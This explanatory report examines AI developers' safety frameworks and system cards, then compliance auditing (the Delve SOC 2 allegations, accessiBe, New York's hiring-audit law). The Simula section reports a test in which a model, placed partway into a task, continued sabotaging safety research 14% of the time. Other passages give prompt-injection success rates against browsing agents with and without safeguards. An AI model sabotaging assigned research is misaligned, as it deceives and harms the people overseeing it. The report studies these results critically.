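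However, the hack would probably have led to some of these measures even without OpenAI's framework. It is also debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development". Many tasks involving Astra stopped, but others continued under the new security rules. Continuing them would be consistent with the promise if OpenAI had already specified the safeguards that a Critical model needs. OpenAI itself again judged whether it had done so.

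### Why developers rewrite their frameworks

Developers have good reasons to revise thresholds. Tests become too easy, sometimes quickly. Axios reports that OpenAI's score on one set of hacking puzzles rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Companies also learn which dangers matter. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the company's revision as a sharper focus on specific risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach covering training as well as release, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was rewriting the framework. This revision was necessary because the old version had paid too little attention to what a model might do before anyone outside the company could use it.

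New laws are another reason. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit the rules in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The new document has sections on risk tiers, on deciding which risks are acceptable, and on how OpenAI approves changes to the document. The section on changes is useful because a company that can change a threshold informally doesn't need to override it. xAI's June framework borrows much of its vocabulary from the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

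The 2026 version commits xAI to more procedure than before. It must assess its models fully at least once a year, test them before public release, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable with a margin of safety. But xAI decides what is acceptable after it has seen the results, and an outsider can no longer use a number to show that a model failed. The old limit of one in two was very weak, but Grok 4.1 came within about ten questions of publicly breaking it.

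OpenAI still has named levels with consequences attached, and it has now used both. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release. For models that only OpenAI employees can use, the overview lists alignment tests and close monitoring, the kind of protection the Midas Project had found missing in February.

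## Whether system cards support the safety claims made from them

A company can follow its safety framework exactly and still release a model on weak evidence, because a rule about test results is only as good as the tests. Developers publish that evidence in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Most people see only a sentence or two drawn from it. In June 2026, Anthropic launched the same model with two different sets of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the model's level of misaligned behaviour "was low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model, and referred readers to the card for details. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) runs to more than 300 pages. To customers who never open it, the card signals only that Anthropic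 ran many tests and was satisfied with the results.

### What a score needs before it supports a claim

Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the developer concludes that the model is safe to release. The score alone doesn't support this. A reader also needs a comparison group, because 60% is alarming if experts score 25% and much less so if first-year students score 90%. The developer also needs a threshold score that would have led to a different conclusion, and has to explain why the test represents the danger, for example by showing that people who try to make biological weapons tend to get stuck on this kind of problem.

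Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models, which showed that the new model did somewhat better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test, which makes the model look better in that comparison. Even so, the expert scores made the model's results look like something Google DeepMind ought to explain rather than routine progress.

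The link between the test and the danger is harder to establish. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), warns that companies test models on narrow tasks and then claim they have broad abilities. For instance, a model that solves Mathematical Olympiad problems may not have reached expert level in mathematical reasoning.

To support a safety claim, a developer often has to show that a model can't do something. But a low score may only mean that the testers gave the model too few attempts or the wrong tools. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, with one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72.

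### The missing threshold in the o3 card

In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI concluded, without giving a threshold, that the model had not reached the High level in biology. It added that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats.

The system card included four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, meaning it was becoming too easy to be useful for comparing strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed the human experts.

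This doesn't show that o3 was dangerous. Answering a question about a failed experiment is much easier than getting the experiment to work, and a novice may not know what to ask. But if beating experts didn't count as High, it isn't clear what would have. OpenAI didn't explain how it got from the scores to its conclusion or say what result would have changed it, so a reader couldn't tell whether any result on these tests would have counted as a fail.

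One of the four tests also failed to detect some progress. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with a single correct answer to each question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, according to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this later recommendation, but anyone who relied on the card would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

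OpenAI seems to have sincerely believed that o3 was close to the High threshold, since it rated ChatGPT Agent as High three months later. Its judgement of o3 may well have been right, but nobody could check it from the system card.

### Three reports against a checklist

The o3 card was among the more detailed ones. Reed and colleagues compared it with the reports on Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro using STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They cover details such as the number of questions, how the developer graded the answers, which safeguards were active, how well humans did, and what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately. All three researchers then settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object.

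The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly met the standard, and for eight, at least one fully met it, so a competitor had published much of what one company left out.

None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. The most important omissions were an example question, full details of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and a concrete statement of what would have refuted the company's conclusion.

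As with the grades for safety frameworks, a low count doesn't mean the model was dangerous. The counts also weight every criterion equally, although failing to state the number of questions is a much smaller fault than failing to say what would count as a bad result. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently. Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

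### What a 2026 card does differently

The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card supports that impression. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the Virology Capabilities Test and that human experts averaged 0.221, which is the score Anthropic says it would consider notable. Several of the other biology tests have similar reference scores.

As with Opus 4, Anthropic applies protections to Mythos 5 against helping people make known biological or chemical weapons. It was harder to judge whether the model could replace the few specialists who can develop new ones. Anthropic decided that it could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models and published the evidence against its conclusion. In one exercise, six teams, each with a biologist and an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised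 in plant diseases. With help from Mythos 5, two of the three teams without such a specialist beat all three teams that had one.

Anthropic also cites two weaknesses. The model rarely produced approaches that reviewers considered genuinely new, and its strategic judgement was poor. It sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them.

The Fable 5 card is far better than the o3 card, because a biologist can read the evidence on both sides and disagree. But the evidence for the two weaknesses that decided the verdict is mostly expert reviewers' impressions, and the biology chapter doesn't specify how good the model's ideas would have to be for Anthropic to change its conclusion. Less depended on the verdict this time, because Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with advanced biology even though it had judged the model to be below the threshold.

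### Audits of published claims

Most published claims about AI models come with much less evidence than this. *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims come from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same benchmarks on many models. Mahule graded each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes principles for AI policy.

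| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Safety claims were the least verifiable, and were about as likely to have no support as good support. However, anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, so the results represent published claims in general better than those in OpenAI's or Anthropic's cards.

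The grades also depend on judgement. Many claims fall into the middle category, and a stricter or more lenient grader could easily have moved them to another. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims, calculated by bootstrapping (recalculating the share on many random redraws from the sample). The interval shows how much the result depends on which claims were sampled. It doesn't account for grader bias, because every redraw uses the same grades.

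Even as a measure of sampling error, the interval is probably too narrow. Its width would be about right for 412 independent claims, but these came from only 92 documents, and a carelessly written card is likely to contain several weak claims.

Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, an audit presented at the same conference, applied the stricter standard that an outsider should be able to validate a claim using only the information released with it. Of 61 claims from 12 model creators, 21% passed. With so few claims, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about an eighth to a third. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran it.

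A claim can fail both audits and still be true. A reader just has to take the developer's word for it.

### Simula's review of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reviewed the documents and did not test the models, which were offline at the time because of a US export control order.

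According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders can't reproduce several of the best benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's own testing software or private grading methods, and others need very large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices across the industry. It rated Anthropic above OpenAI and Google for comparing its models with competitors' and for disclosing contamination, which occurs when a model has trained on the answers to a test. But it criticised Anthropic for disclosing less about contamination than it used to.

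Some of the secrecy makes the results more credible. For two of its biology tests, Anthropic worked with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, which supplied unpublished genetic sequences. Outsiders can't repeat those tests, but the model can't have memorised the answers, and Dyno, not Anthropic, graded the model's responses.

Simula's more serious charge is that Anthropic disclosed safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". Simula considers this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence shows. The card supports Simula's three examples to different degrees.

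The best example is Simula's claim that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The figure comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic prints at length. Simula omits that the institute placed the model partway through a task in which it had apparently already begun sabotaging the research, then measured how often it continued. Mythos 5 did so 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8. When Mythos 5 started the task from scratch, it never sabotaged the research.

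The institute acknowledges that a model may never encounter such a situation in real use. It still considers the increase noteworthy, since a model that slips into bad behaviour by accident ought to stop. Simula's version is therefore too alarming. In the summary of its alignment chapter, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 is "somewhat more vulnerable" to this technique and continues such behaviour "more readily", which is too mild for a rate at least seven times as high. The card's executive summary doesn't mention the finding.

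Simula is also partly right about prompt injection, or attacks through hidden instructions. In the executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and cites its results on coding and general computer use, where it scored between the two. Anthropic leaves out web browsing, where Mythos 5 did worse than both with the safeguards then in use. It also mentions a record result on an outside benchmark, but explains later in the card that Claude models have been at or near maximum performance on that benchmark for several releases, so a new record isn't very informative.

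The charge is weakest on self-harm, because Anthropic admits "some regressions" in the executive summary. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview. Each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the decline might not be real.

Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and concludes that the pattern extends across the leading developers.

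It also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Anthropic changed this two days after the launch. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go to an older model, and users of Anthropic's own apps get a notice.

Anthropic ran an automated check on the card's alignment chapter. It gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything important. The model replied that the chapter "represents the internal picture honestly". Anthropic published the instructions and the reply, and commented that the reply was slightly more positive than the model's accompanying list of concerns seemed to justify.

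This is an unusually candid way to present a favourable verdict, and a reviewer that can search a company's internal discussions could be very useful. But Anthropic didn't publish the list of concerns or commit to act on a bad verdict. The review also covered only the alignment chapter, so it couldn't catch what was missing from the executive summary.

### Results before and after safeguards

A single safety score can also mislead because it describes the model only with its safeguards or only without them. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should publish both. Results without safeguards show what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing the safeguards, and results with safeguards show whether they work.

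Their summary of the argument, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), illustrates this with four models that are now very old. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured dangerous knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough for the models to answer. GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% right, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45%. They then rewrote the questions as requests that somebody building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models with fewer than 15%.

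Knowledge results alone make o1 look as worrying as GPT-4o, while refusal results alone make it look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which knew much less. Together, the results show that o1's safety depended heavily on its safeguards, so a thief who stole the model and removed them would gain a lot. According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI had at the time published both kinds of result for o1, while Anthropic had published only knowledge results for Claude 3.5 and Google only refusal results for Gemini 1.5.

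The results that Anthropic left out of its 2026 executive summary show how much the choice matters. Anthropic measured how often prompt injection succeeded against models browsing the web, with attackers who got ten attempts at each scenario. These are the results for models that reason before they act:

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in use | Updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 6.5% | 0% |
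| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.08% |

Without safeguards, Mythos 5 was slightly safer than Opus 4.8. With the safeguards then in use, attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. In response, Anthropic developed updated safeguards and planned to introduce them across its products. A company could truthfully describe the new model as a little better than Opus 4.8, much worse, or almost perfectly protected, depending on whether it reported the results with no safeguards, the earlier safeguards, or the updated ones.

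The self-harm results change in the same way. With the instructions Anthropic gives the model in its own app, Fable 5's rate of appropriate responses rose from 58% to 96%, higher than for any earlier model in the comparison. The 96% applies to people using that app, but a company that builds its own chatbot on Fable 5 without similar instructions should expect a rate closer to 58%. Anthropic encourages such companies to add their own protections.

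### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers have some good reasons to leave things out. A detailed account of a biology test could teach somebody to make a weapon. If test questions leak, future models may train on them, which would make the test useless. Some methods are valuable to competitors, and thorough testing takes time and money just before a launch. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to review its draft, and listed competitively sensitive information and hints about misuse among the things it did not want to publish.

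These reasons justify keeping most test questions secret, but not withholding every example. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can remove the name of a pathogen from a question, as OpenAI has done before, and that publishing one question does little to spoil a test. They see a stronger case for keeping testing methods secret, since those details might help attackers or competitors. They suggest giving a full account of the methods to an independent reviewer who can vouch for it publicly.

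Other omissions are harder to excuse. The expert scores missing from the Gemini report were available in other publications, so printing them would have revealed nothing new. A developer can also state which results would have changed its conclusion without giving away a recipe or a test question. Doing so is hard mainly because companies weigh many kinds of evidence together and can't always reduce the decision to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which the company could revise as it learns more.

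Anthropic's executive summary omits the browsing results and the institute's 14% figure, but Anthropic published both later in the same document, so secrecy can't explain these gaps either. Including them would have added about two sentences to the summary.

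## Compliance software that sells the certificate

Companies that buy software usually want an outsider to assess the supplier's security, because poor security can expose their customers' data. In the United States they tend to ask for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on how the supplier protects the data it handles. Dozens of software companies now offer to speed up the process, and Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reports that some promise results in weeks or even hours.

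### What the accountant signs

Suppose a payroll company wants to sell to a hospital. It writes down its controls, the measures that should keep data safe. For example, a manager might check each quarter who can open the salary database. Compliance software gathers the evidence, either by connecting to the company's systems or by storing forms and screenshots. A certified public accountant (CPA) then tests the control, perhaps by picking ten people who left that year and checking when each lost access. In a Type I report, the accountant judges only whether the controls are well designed, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

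| Part of the report | Who should write it | Must the writer be independent of the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Accountant | Yes |
| Management's statement that the report is accurate | Company | No |
| Description of the company's systems | Company | No |
| List of controls | Company, often with the software vendor's help | No |
| Tests of each control, and their results | Accountant | Yes |

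The vendor can help with everything the client writes, but it must not write the tests or the opinion, because it earns its money from clients who want a clean report. An accountant can lose independence even if the vendor writes neither. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about vendors that send them most of their clients, impose deadlines, or sell the examination as part of a package and set its price.

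A SOC 2 examination results in an accountant's report, not a pass or fail grade. The accountant can record exceptions or give a qualified opinion, which means that the controls fell short in some important respect. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which sets the standards, stresses that the report is not a certification. But suppliers' websites often say "SOC 2 certified" beside a logo, and a company with serious exceptions can display the same logo as a company with none. The websites may also link to a "trust page" with a green tick next to each control.

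Most people who see the logo can't read the report, because AICPA restricts it to parties who know enough about the system to understand it. The hospital could ask for a copy, but its patients couldn't. Buyers who do get a copy have little reason to study it. Many suppliers need the report only because a contract requires one, and a purchasing department can satisfy that requirement by filing the document. Reading it properly takes time and some knowledge of security, and if the supplier later leaks data, much of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, urges buyers to interpret these reports rather than just collect them.

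### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded the compliance start-up Delve in 2023. It promised that AI would do most of the work and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*. In March 2026 an anonymous customer writing as DeepDelver accused it of faking compliance. The customer's Substack post, *Delve*, describes one company's experience and says that people at other customers compared notes and found the same patterns. Delve denies the central claims.

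According to DeepDelver, Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then lowered the price to $6,000 with a second security certificate and a penetration test (a simulated attack by security experts) included. When the customer's staff first logged in, they could publish a trust page before doing any work. The page already listed a full set of security measures, including data-recovery exercises that the customer never carried out, and the list had not changed by the end of the process. For the tax calculator, the equivalent would be displaying "tests passing" before anyone had written a test.

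The customer then had to complete forms. One was for the minutes of a board meeting and already contained the text, leaving only details such as names and dates to fill in. DeepDelver admits that the company submitted minutes for a meeting that never took place. The text reads more like an agenda than a record, with topics such as "Discussion of financial performance against targets" and a blank for action items, which supports Delve's description of it as a template. But adding a date for a meeting that never happened turns the template into false evidence, and an auditor could have discovered this by asking one director about the meeting.

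DeepDelver also alleges that some employees had not completed their security tasks before the observation period began, and that Delve marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete, with the same boilerplate evidence for each person. This is harder to explain as a template because, if this is true, Delve supplied the false evidence itself.

The platform also had an AI assistant. DeepDelver writes that the assistant called the evidence in the platform insufficient more than half of the time, yet the company passed its audit "with flying colors". These objections are weak evidence against any particular document, because DeepDelver also says that the assistant gave generic advice and seemed to know little beyond which form was open. Delve also allegedly told the company that no customer had ever failed an audit, which is more damaging. If that was true, a pass couldn't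 help a buyer tell a careful Delve customer from a careless one.

The report helped with some sales. According to DeepDelver, quite a few large customers never looked at the report or the trust page. Others sent questionnaires and asked for proof the company didn't have, such as penetration test results, and it lost several deals as a result. This is one seller's experience, but it suggests that the badge worked best on buyers who did little checking.

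### What the leaked drafts contain

In December 2025, someone emailed hundreds of Delve's customers about a spreadsheet that linked to their draft audit reports. Kaushik told customers that human error had made the spreadsheet public, according to an email that DeepDelver reproduces. DeepDelver's team had copies of the drafts and searched them for repeated text.

In that search, 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts contained the same sentence about scanning devices. A shared sentence doesn't make the reports nearly identical, although DeepDelver separately alleges that they are. The sentence also comes from the description of the company's systems, which a vendor may legitimately help with.

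The accountant's sections are stronger evidence. DeepDelver found 259 Type II drafts and says they all had the same tests and results. In every one, the accountant supposedly couldn't test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, which is generous, the chance that all 259 would do so is about two in a million.

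Another control concerned insurance against cyberattacks. All 259 drafts listed it as untestable because there had been no cyber incidents. That reason doesn't fit the control, since an accountant can check whether a company has insurance without waiting for an attack.

Some drafts contained a finished opinion before the customer had described its systems. Someone had typed "g" into nearly every field in one row of the spreadsheet, and the matching draft contained an independent auditor's report with "g" in place of the company's details. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a related allegation that some conclusions were written before the observation period had ended, which would mean they couldn't have been based on evidence from the whole period.

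All of this concerns drafts, so it matters whether the auditors changed them. DeepDelver compared the draft and final reports for a company called Ziina and found that the only difference was the auditor's digital signature, and says the same is true for the other companies in the spreadsheet. DeepDelver also alleges that over six months almost all of Delve's customers went through two audit firms, and that these firms operated from India while using American addresses. The location matters little unless Delve misrepresented it, because an accountant in India can test a control as well as one in the United States, provided that they are licensed to sign and actually do the tests.

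One report, from a different auditor, weakens the most sweeping version of the story. DeepDelver found that Prescient Assurance had written tests and conclusions specific to its client, the AI company Lovable. But the system description still contained Delve's standard text, including claims about secure connections that Prescient had not tested. Prescient may have done everything its role required, but a reader could still believe claims that no accountant had examined.

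### Delve's denials and remedies

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects the accusations one by one:

- Delve doesn't issue SOC 2 reports. Licensed auditors test the controls independently and issue the final reports.
- Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network of accredited firms, which other compliance platforms also use.
- Reports resemble one another because companies adopt standard controls, and the templates come from the auditors.
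- The minutes, policies and forms are starting points, and customers are responsible for correcting them.
- The platform has more than 120 automated integrations with other software, not 14 as DeepDelver claimed.

Standard controls can explain why two companies' reports describe those controls in the same words, but not why they show the same results. Two payroll companies might both require quarterly access reviews, but one might have done them and the other might have forgotten. An earlier article by Delve, which DeepDelver quotes, claimed that "no two audit reports are the same".

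Delve also says that customers receive a draft report before the auditor tests the controls. So both sides agree that drafts came first, but they disagree about whether the auditors then did any real testing. An auditor could test every control and find no reason to change a word of the draft. Given the line about departing customers, it is very hard to believe that this happened for hundreds of companies. The auditors' working papers, which record what they tested and when, would settle the disagreement.

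A few days later, Delve offered customers a free re-audit by an independent, peer-reviewed firm, a free penetration test, and letters from auditors confirming their engagement. It promised to label its templates more clearly as guidance and to let customers see its communication with auditors.

In early April, Kaushik apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting all automation that interacted with audits. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier assurance that nothing was wrong with the auditors or the process, though it isn't an admission of fraud.

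Kaushik also accused DeepDelver of a smear campaign. He said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data, and mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context. He pointed out that DeepDelver had dismissed Delve's AI while acknowledging that it answered 70% of a security questionnaire. DeepDelver had added that dozens of those answers were false. Kaushik also denied that Delve had stolen another start-up's product, saying the code was open source and its licence allowed commercial use.

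The way somebody obtained the drafts has little bearing on what they contain. Kaushik could still be right about DeepDelver's motives, and an anonymous author who admits submitting false minutes is an imperfect source. The re-audits could settle more if Delve published how many of the original conclusions they confirmed.

### Y Combinator, LiteLLM and official action

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its public directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech. Villpress' *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims* reports that Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed that the firm had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. An investor can lose trust in a founder for many reasons, so Delve's removal doesn't establish what happened in the audits.

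On 24 March, five days after the Substack post, attackers published two malicious versions of software made by LiteLLM, a Delve customer, that stole passwords and other credentials. LiteLLM's software connects programs to more than 100 AI models, and developers download it millions of times a day. The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to TechInformed. Mercor, a $10 billion company that supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach linked to the attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

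LiteLLM's website said that it was certified under SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international security standard, and TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. A company can have a sound audit and still suffer a breach, so the attack on LiteLLM does not prove that the certificates were worthless. The attackers got in through Trivy, an automated security scanner that LiteLLM ran when it built its software. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the service that distributes the packages, traces the malicious versions to an access token exposed through Trivy.

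Still, some of the weaknesses were ordinary. LiteLLM said it had kept long-lived release credentials where the scanner could reach them and hadn't pinned the scanner to a known version. A thorough examination might have caught either problem, since SOC 2 covers how a company manages its suppliers. LiteLLM said it would seek new certification through Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and find independent auditors to verify its controls.

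No regulator is known to have made a finding against Delve. Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* describes a notice that AICPA published about allegations against a compliance vendor. In it, AICPA promised to act against its own members if auditors had broken professional standards, lacked a licence or avoided the profession's quality reviews. AICPA can discipline accountants but not software companies.

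### accessiBe's promise to fix any website

The FTC, which had earlier brought the case against TRUSTe, has power over misleading software vendors and used it against accessiBe in a case about web accessibility compliance. The company sells accessWidget, a plug-in that uses AI to make websites easier for people with disabilities to use. It claimed the plug-in could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, and keep it compliant as the content changed.

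Software can easily detect when a photograph lacks a text description for screen readers to read aloud to blind visitors. It is harder to tell whether a description is any good. If the description is "Image of product", a blind shopper can't learn from it whether the coat is red. A tool that counts descriptions can therefore report success on a page that people still can't use.

According to the FTC's January 2025 complaint, accessiBe's accessWidget failed to make basic parts of some customers' websites comply, including menus, headings, tables and images. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe presented articles and reviews as independent opinions without disclosing its connections to the reviewers. Website owners who read reviews to check whether accessWidget worked might therefore have been reading the company's advertising.

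accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and settled without admitting the allegations. The order, which became final in April 2025, bars it from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant, or keep it compliant, unless it has evidence. It must also stop misrepresenting reviews as independent. accessiBe can go on selling the plug-in, and it could even repeat the old promise if it could support it. This seems about right for a product that may well help some visitors without doing everything its maker claimed.

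The FTC could gather evidence more easily than Delve's critics could, because anyone with the right software can visit a public website and find that the menu doesn't work. An outsider trying to establish that an accountant never tested a control needs a confidential report and probably the accountant's files.

### An audit law without a pass mark

New York City tried to make audits public by law. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants and largely determines who advances. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

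The central number is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 120 of 200 men (60%) and 45 of 150 women (30%), the ratio for women is 0.5. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as grounds for suspicion. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, so an employer that publishes the 0.5 has complied with this law and may keep using the tool, although rejected applicants could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

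A decent argument for leaving out a pass mark is that a fixed limit of 0.8 would fail some fair tools and pass some unfair ones. A ratio can be low because the tool is biased or because the applicants differed in relevant experience, and with a small group it can vary widely by chance. Publishing the ratio at least lets applicants and lawyers see it and ask questions.

That works only if employers publish their audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices to applicants. The employers with no audit report to be found, about 95% of the total, were not necessarily all breaking the law. Some may not have used an automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that people still made the decisions, which would put the tool outside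 the law. Employers make that judgement themselves and don't have to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach.

Nearly all the published audits that researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but these audits are probably a flattering sample. Publishing a ratio of 0.5 would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue, so an employer with that result has a strong reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't apply.

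The city could have investigated the silent employers, but it mostly waited for complaints. *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the New York state comptroller, found that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases are only potential because the auditors faced the same problem as the students, but the gap between one and 17 is too large for that problem alone to explain.

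### Who hires the auditor

Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor but lets the employer, or the company that sells the tool, choose and pay that auditor. SOC 2 works the same way. A payroll company that expects a hard examination from one accountant can hire another, and an accountant who finds too many problems may lose both the client and future referrals from the compliance software vendor. When researchers in India stopped factories from choosing or paying their own pollution auditors, the auditors reported more truthfully.

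The AICPA knew about the problem before the allegations against Delve. In Journal of Accountancy's February 2026 article, Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of some low-cost providers, "You can compare any five of their reports, and they're all exactly the same." Firms like Schellman have an interest in saying this because they lose business to cheap competitors, but they are also the most likely to recognise a copied report. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that Delve did not invent the problem, though it may have industrialised it.

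AICPA has since turned O'Brien's comparison into a procedure. Accounting firms in its peer review programme have another firm examine their work every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). In May 2026 AICPA told reviewers that a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may need to compare several files, often about five. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewers should treat engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests as failing professional standards. In June AICPA planned to start contacting reviewers of firms that do SOC 2 work.

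This is an improvement, because a copied report can look fine on its own. Suppose a firm copies 80% of its reports from one template. A reviewer who draws five at random has a 99% chance of getting at least two copies, which should be enough to expose the copying. If the firm copies only 20%, the chance falls to 26%. The procedure should therefore be good at catching a firm that copies most of its reports, but much less reliable against one that copies them for only a few clients.

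Timing is a bigger weakness, because a firm that signs 1,000 reports a year could issue 3,000 between reviews. Lema AI, which sells software for assessing suppliers, points out that a new firm can advertise before anyone has reviewed its work. A firm also normally hires its own reviewer, subject to approval by the programme's administrators, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as the firm. A firm with deficiencies mostly faces corrective measures, such as having to revise its quality system or let an outsider review completed work.

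In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on the SOC 2 criteria, the requirements against which accountants assess a company's controls. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft combines overlapping criteria, drops unnecessary ones and aims to make the reports easier to read. The draft also adds points on AI, including manipulated prompts, poisoned training data and the disclosure of AI-generated output. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after 31 December 2027.

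Clearer reports might persuade a few more buyers to read them, and the AI points address risks that the old criteria barely covered. But the proposals concern what the accountant examines, and the company would still choose and pay the accountant. Better criteria also wouldn't have helped when somebody had written the conclusion before the examination began.

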